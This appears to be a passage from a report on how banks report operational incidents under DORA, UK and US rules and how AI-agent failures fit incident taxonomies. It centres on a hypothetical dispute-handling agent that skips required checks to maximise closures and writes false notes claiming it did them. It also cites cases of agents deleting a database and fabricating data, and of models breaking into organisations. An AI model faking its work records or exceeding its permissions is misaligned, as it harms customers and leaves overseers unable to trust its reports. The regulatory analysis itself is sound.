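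The change to awareness could matter for AI. A monitoring tool might flag a strange pattern of closures on a Friday night, and nobody might read the alert until Monday. The bank would arguably have detected the problem on Friday but not become aware of it until Monday. But the final text doesn't define awareness, and a supervisor might not accept an unread alert as an excuse.

### Weeks before anyone notices

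The fixed time limits all start after the incident occurs. If any of them started when it occurred, the bank would have missed the deadline for reporting the dispute agent's false closures long before the analyst found them. The later start makes the duty possible to meet, but it also lets a bank with poor monitoring learn of a problem 18 days late and still report it on time.

Supervisors can see this delay only if the report includes both dates. DORA requires the time of detection in the first report and the time of occurrence in the intermediate one. On the UK form, the time of occurrence is optional throughout. If the bank leaves it blank, the form calculates the incident's duration from detection. For the dispute agent, that duration would leave out 18 days of false closures. But the FCA expects firms to fill in optional fields when they have the information, which the bank could get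 from its logs.

### Early signs that look like ordinary error

If a complaints handler had corrected a false case note on 6 April and taken no further action, the bank would have had evidence of the problem 13 days before the analyst discovered it. It would be harsh to say that the bank was aware of an incident on 6 April, because a single false note looks like a mistake and doesn't reveal a pattern. The bank would find this much harder to argue if its staff had made ten similar corrections in a week.

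The GDPR has the most developed answer to this problem. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, treats an organisation as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation first, if it starts promptly. DORA doesn't adopt this approach, but it would work well there. An analyst who has seen three odd closures could spend the morning checking the tool logs, but the bank could not wait for a full explanation of the agent's behaviour.

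People may also notice an incident but misunderstand what kind it is. OpenAI's security team treated its agents' activity in July 2026 as an outage. If the event had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI could have argued that its 15 days began only when staff understood what the agents had been doing. A regulator could have replied that OpenAI discovered the event on 5 July and failed to investigate it properly. The word "discovering" in the statute supports either reading.

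### Evidence that the developer holds

A bank may need the developer's help to learn whether a model update caused the behaviour, or whether other customers have seen it. Waiting for that help rarely has to delay the first report, which doesn't have to state the cause, but it can delay the final one.

UK regulators give a firm up to 60 working days after the incident is resolved, instead of 30, to finish reporting if the root cause is not immediately known or a third party holds the necessary information. The firm has to explain the delay and say when it expects to finish. The PRA also expects it to take reasonable steps to get the root cause from the third party, so a bank should ask the developer early and keep a record of the request.

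DORA has no equivalent extension. A firm that can't meet a deadline must explain the delay to its supervisor before the deadline passes. But the month for the final report restarts with each updated intermediate report, so a bank that receives useful information from the developer in the third week can send an update and gain more time to analyse it.

Sometimes the developer knows about the incident before the victim does, as Anthropic did when its models broke into organisations that hadn't noticed. If one of the victims had been a bank, DORA's 24-hour limit would have started only when the bank became aware, however long the developer took to tell it. The GDPR requires a company that processes data for another to tell that other company about a breach without undue delay, but this wouldn't cover a developer whose model broke in from outside, because the developer isn't processing data for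 the bank.

### Delay by not deciding

When the time limit for reporting runs from a decision by the firm, the firm can postpone the deadline by delaying that decision. Delay is easy to justify when a model has misbehaved, because the firm can always run another test or ask the developer another question.

DORA's 24-hour limit from awareness is meant to prevent this, but a firm that classifies the incident as major after the 24 hours have passed still has four hours from classification to report. The regulation sets no deadline for classification. Suppose the bank becomes aware of the dispute agent's behaviour at 09:00 on 19 April. If it classifies the incident as major at 08:00 the next day, it has until 09:00 to report, but if it does so at 10:00, it has until 14:00.

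The late-classification rule is still necessary because some incidents become serious only on the second or third day. To guard against abuse, the first report must give the times of detection and classification. A supervisor who sees a four-day gap can then ask what new information led the bank to classify the incident when it did.

The UK's 24-hour period depends even more on the firm's decision. *New FCA rules on operational incident reporting*, a guide by the law firm TLT, says the period starts when the firm determines that a threshold is met, not when it detects the incident. But the binding rule requires a report as soon as practicable. A bank that had enough evidence on Monday but scheduled its threshold meeting for Friday could say that the 24 hours had not begun, but it would struggle to show that it had acted as soon as practicable. The FCA has reason to be suspicious of delay,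 because it found that many firms were reporting incidents several days after first detecting them.

UK firms also have less reason to put off the decision, because they can easily correct it. The FCA doesn't penalise a firm for reporting only after an incident escalates. If a bank reports and then concludes that no threshold was met, it can withdraw the report by finalising it. Smaller firms, which file a shorter form, withdraw theirs by contacting the regulator. The PRA accepts that a firm can judge only on the information it has at the time, and that the firm may need more than 24 hours if the incident takes up all its resources.

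The US rules differ on how long a firm may take to decide whether an incident is reportable. The banking agencies proposed to start the 36 hours when a bank "believes in good faith" that it has a notifiable incident, but changed this to when the bank "determines" that it has one. They set no limit on the time a bank may take to decide. The SEC requires companies to determine materiality "without unreasonable delay" after discovering an incident. One of its examples of unreasonable delay is deliberately postponing a meeting of the board committee that has to decide. A company that kept commissioning studies of its agent's motives could also be delaying unreasonably, because false records can harm investors whatever produced them.

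### The dispute agent's timetable

Suppose the bank becomes aware of the incident when the analyst notices it at 09:00 on Monday 19 April 2027. By 15:00 the bank has found from the logs that the false closures began on 1 April, it expects its costs to exceed €100,000, and it classifies the incident as major under DORA. For comparison, suppose it also decides at 15:00 that the incident meets a UK threshold, although that is borderline. It finishes correcting the files and returns to normal service on Monday 26 April.

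| Step | DORA | UK, general limit | UK, payment firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 19:00 on 19 April | 15:00 on 20 April | 13:00 on 19 April |
| Next report | 72 hours after the first, so 19:00 on 22 April at the latest | As soon as practicable after a significant change | As soon as practicable after a significant change |
| Report of the return to normal | 26 April | As soon as practicable after resolution | As soon as practicable after resolution |
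| Final report | 26 May | 9 June | 9 June |

Under DORA, the four hours from classification end at 19:00 on Monday, before the 24 hours from awareness end at 09:00 on Tuesday. The intermediate report is due on Thursday even if the bank has learned nothing new. The bank must also send an updated report when its operations return to normal, and the final report is due within a month of that update.

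DORA lets some firms file by noon on the next working day when a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, but banks can do this only for the final report. If the analyst had noticed the problem on a Saturday, the bank would have needed someone available that day who could classify the incident and file the report.

The four-hour limit for payment firms probably applies, because banks that provide payment services count as payment service providers and disputed charges are part of that business. If the four hours are counted from 09:00, they end at 13:00, two hours before the bank has decided that there is anything to report.

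The bank could argue for 19:00 instead, on the grounds that it can't detect a major incident until it knows that the incident meets a threshold for being major. The FCA's direction counts four hours from "first detecting a major operational or security incident". However, the FCA's guidance refers to first detecting "the incident", and its amended guidance for payment firms counts from "the moment the incident was detected", which both weaken the bank's argument.

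The guidance is the safer basis for planning, even though the deadline can pass before the bank knows whether it has to report. By late morning the bank should have a provisional view of whether customers face serious harm. If they might, it can report by 13:00 and withdraw the report later. If the harm becomes apparent only at 15:00, the bank should file at once and explain the timing, and the FCA's policy on escalation should support its explanation.

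The UK's other limits are looser than DORA's. The bank has until Tuesday afternoon under the general limit, need not send an update until something significant changes, and has two more weeks for the final report. If the developer is slow to explain the model's behaviour, the bank could delay the final UK report until late July. A bank subject to both regimes would probably prepare the DORA report first and reuse its facts for the UK form.

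If an incident is especially urgent or significant, the FCA suggests phoning or emailing the firm's supervisor before filing the report.

### A first report without a known cause

The bank can complete its first report without knowing why the agent invented its checks. Under DORA, it has to describe the incident, say how and when the bank discovered it, list the criteria that made it major, name the member states affected and say whether it has activated a business continuity plan. It has to give the incident's origin only "where available", and the root cause is not due until the final report. The European Commission limited the first report to the most significant information so that reporting would not hinder the response.

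The UK's first report is similar. It has eleven mandatory fields for a bank, including a description, the time of detection and the recovery actions taken and planned. The cause is optional, and the firm can select "Unknown" as the origin. The firm isn't yet asked for the number of customers affected. During the FCA's consultation, some firms worried that they would have to speculate about the cause to complete the first report, so the regulator reduced the information it requires at that stage.

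US rules are similarly flexible. The bank rule doesn't require a particular format, so a phone call or email is enough. A listed company can state in its Form 8-K that it has not yet determined some of the required details, then file an amendment when it has.

In its first report on the dispute agent, the bank could describe the unchecked closures and the false notes. It could add that the earliest case found so far dates from 1 April, that it has suspended the agent's access to the case files, and that it has found no sign of an intruder but is still looking. It should say that the cause is unknown and when it expects to know more.

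The bank should not write "software error" just because it sounds cautious, since the phrase makes a claim about the cause and could lead a supervisor to treat the incident as an ordinary bug. Writing "the agent deceived our staff" would suggest that the bank has already ruled out hallucination and outside manipulation. UK firms are also subject to rules against giving the regulator inaccurate or misleading information, so the bank should separate what it has observed from what it suspects.

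Connect carries earlier entries forward into each new phase of the UK form, so a guess made on the first day will remain in later phases unless someone changes it.

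## Classifying the event on the form

The bank must assign codes to the dispute agent incident by the time it files its final report. It can give the full account in a description box, but supervisors who compare thousands of incidents mostly count codes, so they may never find a badly coded event again. These forms were designed for equipment failures, staff mistakes and criminal attacks. An agent that reports checks it never made doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

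### DORA's incident types and root causes

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) contains DORA's reporting template. Firms state the type of incident from the intermediate report onwards and its root cause only in the final report. They can select several options for each, according to the European Commission's *Data glossary and instructions for the reporting of major incidents* (2025).

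The six incident types are cybersecurity-related, process failure, system failure, external event, payment-related and other. Three of them reappear among the five high-level root causes, so the template partly mixes up what happened with why it happened. Each root cause has more detailed codes:

| High-level root cause | Detailed codes |
|---|---|
| Malicious actions | Deliberate internal actions; physical damage, manipulation or theft; fraudulent actions |
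| Process failure | Insufficient monitoring and control; unclear responsibilities; failures in ICT risk management, operations or project management; inadequate policies; inadequate acquisition, development or maintenance of systems; other |
| System failure or malfunction | Hardware capacity, maintenance or ageing; software configuration; software performance; network configuration; physical damage; other |
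| Human error | Omission; mistake; lack of skills or knowledge; inadequate resources; miscommunication; other |
| External event | Natural disaster; third-party failure; other |

None of the codes mentions AI. "Malicious actions" is the only root cause without an "other" option.

Several codes describe part of what went wrong with the dispute agent. The easiest to defend is insufficient monitoring, because no control caught the skipped checks for 18 days. The bank can specify "monitoring of policy adherence" in the third level of codes. "Software configuration" includes misconfigured parameters, which could cover a reward for closing cases. If the bank never tested whether the agent would skip checks under that reward, "insufficient software testing" is accurate too.

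Those codes cover why the bank had a faulty agent and failed to notice, but the agent's conduct has no code of its own. The best option is "system failure: other", which the bank then has to explain. The European Commission's *Templates for the reporting of major incidents* (2025) provides field 4.4 for that explanation and field 4.5 for a fuller account of the causes.

The wording in field 4.5 also matters for recurring incidents, because under the glossary firms should compare specific apparent causes rather than the broad categories. A firm couldn't add two agents' incidents together just because both have the code for monitoring failure.

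A firm that selects "cybersecurity-related" must also name the techniques "used by the threat actor". The list includes phishing and ransomware but not prompt injection, so a bank whose agent followed a hidden instruction would probably have to choose "other". No threat actor was involved in the dispute agent's case, so its bank should leave the cybersecurity type unselected.

### FIRE and the UK form

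The FIRE format separates events from causes more strictly. The FSB found that authorities' lists of incident types often confused the two. "Phishing", for example, is a way to cause a data breach, not a separate kind of event. FIRE therefore uses the bow-tie method, named after a diagram with causes on one side, the event in the middle and consequences on the other.

FIRE has five incident types: business disruption (which includes system and execution failures), a non-disruptive compromise of security, data breach, financial theft or fraud, and information disorder. Information disorder is the spread of false or reality-based information, "whether malicious or not". It is a better fit than anything in DORA's list for the chat agent that misinforms savers. Business disruption is the best fit for the dispute agent, because "data breach" requires a compromise of security, and choosing it would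 reopen the argument about whether there was one.

For each affected service, a firm also selects a type of disruption. "Manipulation" covers creating or modifying information related to the service, with or without authorisation, and describes the false notes well. "Degradation" means that a service is running below its acceptable level, and would describe the unchecked disputes. The UK form borrows from this list, but the types in the FCA's guidance don't include degradation.

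FIRE's standard severity rating reflects how much of an organisation has to respond. It runs from nil to extreme, while the UK form has only low, medium and high. The dispute agent event would be rated low if the disputes team handled it alone and medium if the bank activated its crisis arrangements, though it would affect the same 14,000 customers either way.

FIRE sorts 27 specific causes into six families: internal process failures, human causal factors, information system failures, external dependency failures, hazards, and malicious acts. The firm can mark each cause as root or contributory. For the dispute agent, the root cause would be "design, development and testing", which includes badly defined requirements. Poor process monitoring would be contributory, because it leads to an incident only when combined with another failing.

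The agent's conduct best matches FIRE's description "intentional deviation from expected behaviours", but FIRE lists this as a form of human error, so the code would be accurate only if a clerk, rather than the agent, had faked the checks.

FIRE comes closest to describing misaligned behaviour when it lists reliability, defined as "consistent intended behaviour and results", among the properties that an incident can damage. The UK form follows FIRE here, so the bank's final report could name software as the affected resource and reliability as the damaged property. That would be correct, but the same entries could describe a server that crashes repeatedly, so they wouldn't identify the event as an AI failure.

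Firms also report the incident's origin, meaning who or what led to it. The main options are internal, third party and external. For the dispute agent, the origin is internal if the bank's reward produced the behaviour and third party if the developer's training did. The bank may need to select "unknown" until it knows which applies.

The UK form has only two incident types, disruption and data loss, which match the two halves of the UK definition. Data loss is the safer choice for the dispute agent because it includes damage to the integrity of customers' data. A bank must give a cause when it closes the report, but smaller firms using the standard form can leave the cause blank and don't have to update the report later. The regulator may therefore never receive a cause code for an AI failure at a small broker.

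### Basel's seven kinds of loss

Banks also classify operational losses for a different purpose, which is to help them and their supervisors judge how much capital they need. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, established seven event types in its Basel II rules of 2004:

- internal fraud;
- external fraud;
- employment practices and workplace safety;
- clients, products and business practices;
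- damage to physical assets;
- business disruption and system failures;
- execution, delivery and process management.

The last type is the most natural fit for the dispute agent because its examples include the misoperation of a model or system. But "clients, products and business practices" covers negligent failures to meet obligations to customers, so a loss officer could reasonably put compensation for late refunds there. The choice would affect whether a reader of the bank's loss data concluded that the problem was faulty processing or unfair treatment of customers.

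Internal fraud includes acts intended to circumvent company policy, but it must involve an internal party, which in 2004 plainly meant a person. A human who faked the checks to earn a bonus would probably fall into this category.

### Taxonomies made for AI

Some of the schemes researchers have developed for classifying AI incidents and risks allow an AI to be the cause. The causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository classifies a risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The dispute agent is clearly an AI cause after deployment. Intent is harder to code, although the taxonomy treats an outcome as intentional if it was the expected result of pursuing a goal, so coders don't have to infer the agent's mental state. The false notes were a predictable result of pursuing closures, but the bank hadn't expected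 them, and two careful coders could disagree about whose expectation counts.

The harm framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies consequences. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. Customers who didn't get refunds they were owed suffered a tangible financial loss. The framework would classify that loss the same way if an equipment fault, rather than a misaligned model, had caused it.

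The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what a system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault made it misbehave. For the dispute agent, the goal would be resolving payment disputes, the method would be a language model with access to tools, and the failure would be a reward that didn't match the bank's real objective. Coders mark each entry as "known" or "potential". These labels would be useful on financial forms because a bank could record a suspected cause without presenting it as established.

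The newest scheme, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), is specifically about agents. It catalogues 487 public records of events involving agents and other AI systems, and labels an event a "safety failure" only if no adversary supplied a trigger. Separate fields record the agent's role (whether it acted, was a target or produced output that a human acted on), how independently it worked, and whether a real party suffered harm.

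The dispute agent incident would count as a safety failure in which the agent acted and caused real harm. The agent would count as fully autonomous because it worked through a stream of cases with no human approving each closure. Kumar and colleagues rate a coding agent from the software company Replit as only semi-autonomous. That agent reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to make changes, but it was working on a task a user had given it.

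The registry contains 92 safety failures, and 87 of them caused real harm. A spontaneous failure that harms nobody is unlikely to become public, so this high proportion doesn't show that agents acting without an adversary are especially dangerous. The number of failures does show that such events are common enough to need a category. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a security benchmark whose 1,054 test cases all involve an attacker's instruction. A bank that tested its agent only against such instructions would never have looked for the dispute agent's behaviour.

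The registry has no independent measure of agreement on its labels, because one curator assigned or settled them and the second reviewer could see them while checking. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

### The dispute agent in each scheme

The table shows the most defensible coding if the bank finds that its reward caused the behaviour and that no outsider was involved.

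| Scheme | Coding | What the coding omits |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, incident type | Payment-related; process failure; other | The agent's conduct, except in the text under "other" |
| DORA, root cause | Process failure: insufficient monitoring. System failure: other | Same |
| FIRE | Business disruption; manipulation; design, development and testing (root); process monitoring (contributory); origin internal | That software did something FIRE lists only for people |
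| UK form | Data loss; origin internal | That an AI system was involved |
| Basel | Execution, delivery and process management | The failure to treat customers properly |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; after deployment; intent disputed | The effect on customers |
| CSET harm framework | Tangible financial loss that has occurred | The cause |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Dispute resolution; language model; mismatched reward | Who suffered and how badly |
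| Agent Incident Registry | Safety failure; agent acted; fully autonomous; real harm | Whether the agent misled its overseers |

Only the MIT causal taxonomy and the Agent Incident Registry identify the agent as the actor, and none of these classifications records the deception. Even the registry would give the same main labels to an agent that openly closed 14,000 disputes without checking them.

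### Neither malice nor human error

The code "malicious actions: deliberate internal actions" fits this event poorly, even though the agent was inside the bank and skipped the checks systematically. If the bank selected it, DORA's template would require a description of the attacker's methods and of how the attack got in, and the bank would have nothing to write. FIRE defines a threat actor as an individual, group or organisation with malicious intent. A malicious code might also lead the supervisor to start looking for a dishonest employee.

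"Human error" fits better, because people chose the reward, connected the agent to the case files and decided not to check samples of its work. On this view every software failure is ultimately a human error, and the code is a useful reminder that the bank remains responsible. The bank should select "mistake" if its investigation finds that someone overlooked an obvious danger in the reward.

"Human error" is a misleading description of the agent's conduct, though. DORA's detailed codes for human error include poor training, understaffing and miscommunication, so a reader would expect the remedy to be a better-trained or larger team. The bank could retrain everyone in the disputes department, and the agent would still have an incentive to skip checks. Supervisors would also learn almost nothing from the category, because people design and approve every system, so any system failure could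 be classed as human error.

### What a malfunction code leaves out

An engineer in a hurry would naturally choose "System malfunction". The label is accurate in that the dispute agent failed to do its job, but it suggests that a component stopped working, when the agent did very well at what the bank rewarded. Restarting it or giving it more computing power would not fix the problem, and a more capable model might fake the notes more convincingly.

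More importantly, the word "malfunction" alone doesn't tell the supervisor that the bank's records may be unreliable. Records written before a database crash are usually still good, but when an agent has falsified its own work, the bank has to doubt everything else the agent recorded, perhaps including figures the bank has already given to its supervisor. A supervisor who doesn't know this has no reason to ask how the bank verified its count of affected customers.

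"Process failure" is more informative because it points to the missing control. It would probably lead the bank to introduce sampling, which is the right response whatever the agent's motive. But the same code applies when a clerk forgets a monthly reconciliation. That calls for a reminder, whereas an agent that writes false notes needs a check that doesn't rely on them.

DORA lets the bank select both codes and describe the rest in field 4.5, so a diligent bank can give its own supervisor an accurate account. But totals of the codes leave out those descriptions. If ten banks each reported that an agent from the same developer had faked its work, the totals would show ten more system or process failures, and someone would have to compare the descriptions to see a pattern.

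### The major incidents of 2025

Figures already exist for DORA's first year. The European Supervisory Authorities break down the 3,383 major incidents as follows:

| Category | Share by incident type | Share by root cause |
|---|---|---|
| System failure or malfunction | 51% | 50% |
| External event | 27% | 32% |
| Process failure | – | 19% |
| Payment-related | 18% | – |
| Human error | – | 12% |
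| Cybersecurity-related | 10% | – |

A dash means that the category isn't an option in that list or that the supervisors' commentary gives no overall figure. It also gives no overall share for malicious actions as a root cause. The root-cause shares add up to more than 100% because firms can select several options. Failures at third parties accounted for 29% of all incidents.

These figures do not show which incidents involved AI, because the published categories do not include one for it. The supervisors' report mentions AI only to warn that firms' defences must keep pace with the potential use of highly capable AI-driven tools. If AI agents caused 200 of the incidents, most would probably be among the roughly 1,700 system failures, and the table could look the same as if agents had caused none. The report is therefore not evidence that AI failures are either rare or common in European finance.

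Other weaknesses in the data could affect AI cases in particular. The supervisors left out about 15% of the incidents notified in 2025 because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. An incident with an obscure cause takes longer to close, so incidents involving misbehaving models may be overrepresented among those left out. The supervisors also suspect that some firms don't select every option that applies, and that this may hide payment-related incidents. A bank that ticked only "system failure" for the dispute agent would add to that problem.

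National supervisors hold the individual reports and could search the descriptions for words such as "agent" or "model". Firms must also describe the affected software, including its version and any outside provider where available, so some reports may already name an AI model. The European Supervisory Authorities plan to make more use of DORA's register of firms' technology contracts alongside incident reports. This could reveal a cluster of incidents at customers of one AI developer, if the banks had named it.

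### An AI field or free text

A code for AI would make these events easy to count, but the financial industry has reason to resist more fields. GFMA (2024), a global alliance of financial trade bodies, commented on a draft of FIRE that had 99 fields, 51 of them not marked as essential. It warned that if each authority added its own fields, that would defeat the purpose of a common format. The FSB cut the total to 87 in the final version. If Germany, France and Britain each created their own AI code, a bank operating in all three countries would have to classify the same agent under three different codes.

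Technology-based categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Revising the categories often would fix this but make it harder to compare one year with the next. A plain "AI involved" box is too broad, because as AI writes more of the software that banks run, almost every system failure could qualify.

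Free text avoids both problems. It needs no change in the law. A bank can write that an agent recorded checks it hadn't made, and doesn't have to choose between "hallucination" and "deception". Supervisors could now use language models to read thousands of descriptions in many languages, which weakens the old argument that only codes allow analysis at scale.

But no search can recover a fact that the bank left out. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports. They contrast the European Commission's AI Act template with the more structured framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Commission's template has questions such as "What went wrong with the system?", which a bank could answer with "software issue, now resolved" and reveal almost nothing. The OECD's categories include overreliance,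 intentional misuse and human error, and people filing reports can add detail about failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

The case for a structured field is stronger, provided it records an AI system's role and not its motive. Adding "AI failure" to the list of root causes would repeat the mistake that FIRE's bow-tie design corrects, because an AI service can fail when its data centre floods, and the root cause is then the flood. A separate field would be better, in which the firm states whether an AI system acted, was attacked or gave output on which a person relied, with "none" and "unknown" as further options. A second field could record whether an adversary triggered the event. The dispute agent's incident would be recorded as "acted" and "no adversary", and a supervisor could quickly find similar cases.

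Few banks could prove a model's motive, so the form shouldn't have a box for "deception". A box for "the system gave its overseers false information about its own actions" would cover what banks can prove from their logs. It would include some hallucinations, but supervisors need to know about those too, because false records mislead an investigation whatever their cause.

Firms wouldn't apply even these fields consistently. Kumar and colleagues flagged their own judgement about the AI's role as debatable in 113 of 487 records (23%), although they were specialists with time to think. A compliance officer with a deadline will do worse. But even an imperfect field would give supervisors a set of cases to read, which the 2025 figures cannot provide.

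An authority could begin recording AI involvement without adding a new field. FIRE allows authorities to issue guidance on what firms should write in its open text boxes, so a supervisor could tell firms to begin the description with a fixed phrase whenever an AI system's action contributed to the incident. Changing DORA's own lists would require amending the implementing regulation. FIRE is easier to revise because the FSB maintains and may update the machine-readable version in its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) taxonomy package* (2025). The FSB also plans a workshop in 2027 to decide whether the format needs changes, which would be a good occasion to propose a common AI field before national versions multiply.

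## AI and algorithm failures in regulated firms

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of an AI agent deceiving the bank, insurer or broker using it. The nearest well-known example is from 2025, when a Replit coding agent deleted a live database at SaaStr, a software start-up with no financial supervisor to report to. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), the agent then reportedly fabricated reports and generated fake data, including 4,000 users who didn't exist. If a bank's agent did this to customer records, there would be a strong case for classifying the incident as a loss of data integrity.

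The public cases at regulated firms involve failures such as a mistyped order, wrong credit scores and a leak of customer data to an AI tool. There is no evidence in any of them that a model pursued the wrong goal.

### How a case becomes public

Supervisors keep incident reports confidential, so the public usually learns of a failure from other sources. A regulator may publish an enforcement notice, often years later. A listed company may have to tell its investors, a customer may complain online, or a researcher may publish details of a flaw. If a bank caught its AI agent reporting checks it had not done, told its supervisor and compensated the affected customers, the incident might never become public.

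This problem also affects databases of AI incidents. When Gupta and colleagues searched several of them in December 2024, they could not find some algorithmic trading incidents that news sites or regulators had already reported. They blame the confidentiality of firms' reports and the lack of finance-specific fields in general databases. However, their most prominent example of a missing incident, the fall in Japanese and US shares on 5 August 2024, may not have been an AI incident. The International Monetary Fund official they cite suggested only that AI-driven trading may have influenced it.

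The registry of agent incidents that Kumar and colleagues compiled leaves out non-generative models that decide who is eligible for something, so it would omit a conventional credit model that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants. The registry also depends heavily on a few prolific publishers. Among its records of generative AI systems that took an action, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues warn against using such figures as failure rates, since nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

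These seven cases show how the reporting rules apply to real events. The last column of the table applies current rules, including the UK regime that starts in March 2027, as if each event happened again. The cases can't show how often AI fails in finance. None of them involves a deceptive agent, but that is weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

| Case | Type of system | What went wrong | Would a report be due? |
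|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2022 | Fixed-rule algorithm | Trader's typing error; weak controls | UK general duties: yes. Incident regimes: doubtful |
| Equifax, 2022 | Statistical model | Coding error in the inputs | UK: probably. DORA: firm not covered |
| Two Sigma, penalised in 2025 | Statistical models | Employee's unauthorised changes | DORA, for a similar EU firm: almost certainly. US: doubtful |
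| PayPal, 2024 | Language model | False statement to a customer | No, on the known facts |
| Taipei bank, 2025 | Probably a statistical model | False fraud alert | No, on the known facts |
| Community Bank, 2026 | Probably a language model | Staff misuse | SEC: yes, and the company filed one |
| Unnamed bank's chatbot, 2026 | Language model | Security flaw, fixed before any known attack | No; near miss |

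### A $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London office meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*, the trader created a basket worth $444 billion instead. Citigroup's controls blocked part of the order, but the rest went to an algorithm designed to sell large orders in portions over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

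A person made the mistake. The algorithm executed the order as given, so this was neither misaligned behaviour nor a software error. The bank's controls failed to stop the mistake, and the FCA criticised their "poor design" and called the real-time monitoring "ineffective".

Two regulators fined the bank a total of about £61.6 million in 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) *Final Notice* (2024) imposed £33.88 million for breaches of three of its general rules and of a rule that requires effective systems and risk controls for algorithmic trading. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes this as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £27,766,200. The Trade's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* explains that the FCA relied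 on a similar rule about trading systems and on its principles of skill, care and diligence and of management and control. Because all of these rules concern how well a firm controls its systems, the penalties don't show whether an incident report would have been due.

It is unclear whether Citigroup's sudden $1.4 billion sale would be reportable under the new UK regime. The sale could plausibly threaten market integrity, which is one of the FCA's reporting thresholds. But it may not be an operational incident, because the definition requires an effect on a user outside the firm. Other investors may have sold at worse prices that morning, but Citigroup had not been providing them with a service. The FCA's example of a mistaken payment file involves similar errors, but it is clearly an incident because customers' payments failed.

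A similar error at an EU firm would raise the same difficulty under DORA. The error would easily meet two of the criteria for a major incident, because it would cost more than €100,000 and attract press coverage. The firm could still argue that an order entered by an authorised trader did not compromise the security of its systems.

The older duties avoid this problem. The UK's general rules require a firm to tell the FCA about a significant failure of its systems or controls, and this event would very likely count as one. Exchanges also have to report disorderly trading to their own regulators. Supervisors would almost certainly hear of the event, though perhaps not on an incident form.

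Knight Capital, a US broker, had a more expensive failure in August 2012. It had left obsolete code on one of its eight order-routing servers, and the code sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million in 2013 for failing to control the risks of its market access. Knight's system also followed fixed rules, but unlike Citigroup's, it did something nobody had asked for. A similar failure would fit DORA's definition better than Citigroup's because the systems themselves malfunctioned, and it would again easily meet two of the criteria for a major incident.

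Both failures were easy to notice. Citigroup's trader spotted the mistake and cancelled the order the same morning, and Knight's staff could see the losses mounting. An agent that reports checks it never ran gives no comparable signal.

### Wrong scores and altered models

For about three weeks in March and April 2022, the US credit bureau Equifax sent lenders some incorrect credit scores. A coding error had given its scoring models wrong values for inputs such as the age of a person's oldest account. Equifax said the scores of fewer than 300,000 people moved by 25 points or more. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax to pay $15 million, mainly for mishandling consumers' disputes about their credit reports. The order also dealt with the incorrect scores.

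The statistical models that produced the scores had not drifted. They calculated correctly from incorrect inputs. There was no intrusion and the service stayed up, so of the seven cases this one is closest in its effects to the dispute agent's false notes, which put inaccurate information in other people's files while the service seemed to work normally.

DORA would not require the bureau to report a repeat, because it does not cover consumer credit bureaus. The UK does regulate them, and there the wrong scores would probably count as an operational incident because they are inaccurate data about identifiable people. Whether the bureau had to report it would depend on how much harm those people suffered. Someone who paid slightly more for a credit card could recover easily, but someone who lost a house purchase might not.

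The EU AI Act names credit scoring as a high-risk use, and from December 2027 a scoring system that gave wrong results would be malfunctioning under the Act. The malfunction would be a serious incident only if it led to one of the Act's grave harms. Random errors across all kinds of borrowers would not obviously infringe fundamental rights on a large scale, even if they affected many people. The case for a report would be much stronger if the coding error had mostly lowered the scores of one ethnic group.

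The word "unauthorized" would again make the SEC's cyber disclosure rule hard to apply, since someone presumably approved the code even though nobody approved the error.

A clearer case of unauthorised change occurred at Two Sigma, a US investment manager that trades using statistical models. The SEC found that the firm knew by March 2019 of weaknesses that could let staff alter its models, but didn't fix them until August 2023. Meanwhile, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, so the firm made investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and in January 2025 agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

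A person altered these models, so this was insider misuse. The incident is still relevant to whether an AI agent can act without authorisation, because the employee was technically able to change the models but did not have the firm's permission. If a bank told its agent to check each case before closing it, the bank would need a good reason to treat unchecked closures differently.

If an investment manager in the EU discovered the same thing today, it would almost certainly have a major incident under DORA. Unauthorised changes that leave a model's settings wrong are a loss of integrity, and the duration and cost would be far above the thresholds. Whether it would be reportable in the US is less certain. Two Sigma isn't a bank or a listed company, so neither the bank rule nor the SEC's disclosure rule would apply. Since December 2023, large hedge fund advisers have had to tell the SEC within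 72 hours of significant disruption or degradation of a fund's critical operations. But Two Sigma could argue that its operations were running normally because its models kept trading throughout, even though they were making the wrong trades.

### Mistakes that reached one customer

In July 2024, PayPal's generative AI chatbot told a customer, Kiri Wagstaff, that a transaction had been declined when no such transaction existed. Wagstaff wrote on her personal website that the chatbot volunteered this before she could type a question. She called PayPal to find out what had happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, describes the harm as confusion and unnecessary work for her and PayPal's support staff.

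This was a language-model error. The AI Incident Database classifies it as unintentional, and there is no sign that the false statement served any objective. If anything, it worked against the company, because frightened customers telephone and a chatbot is meant to reduce calls.

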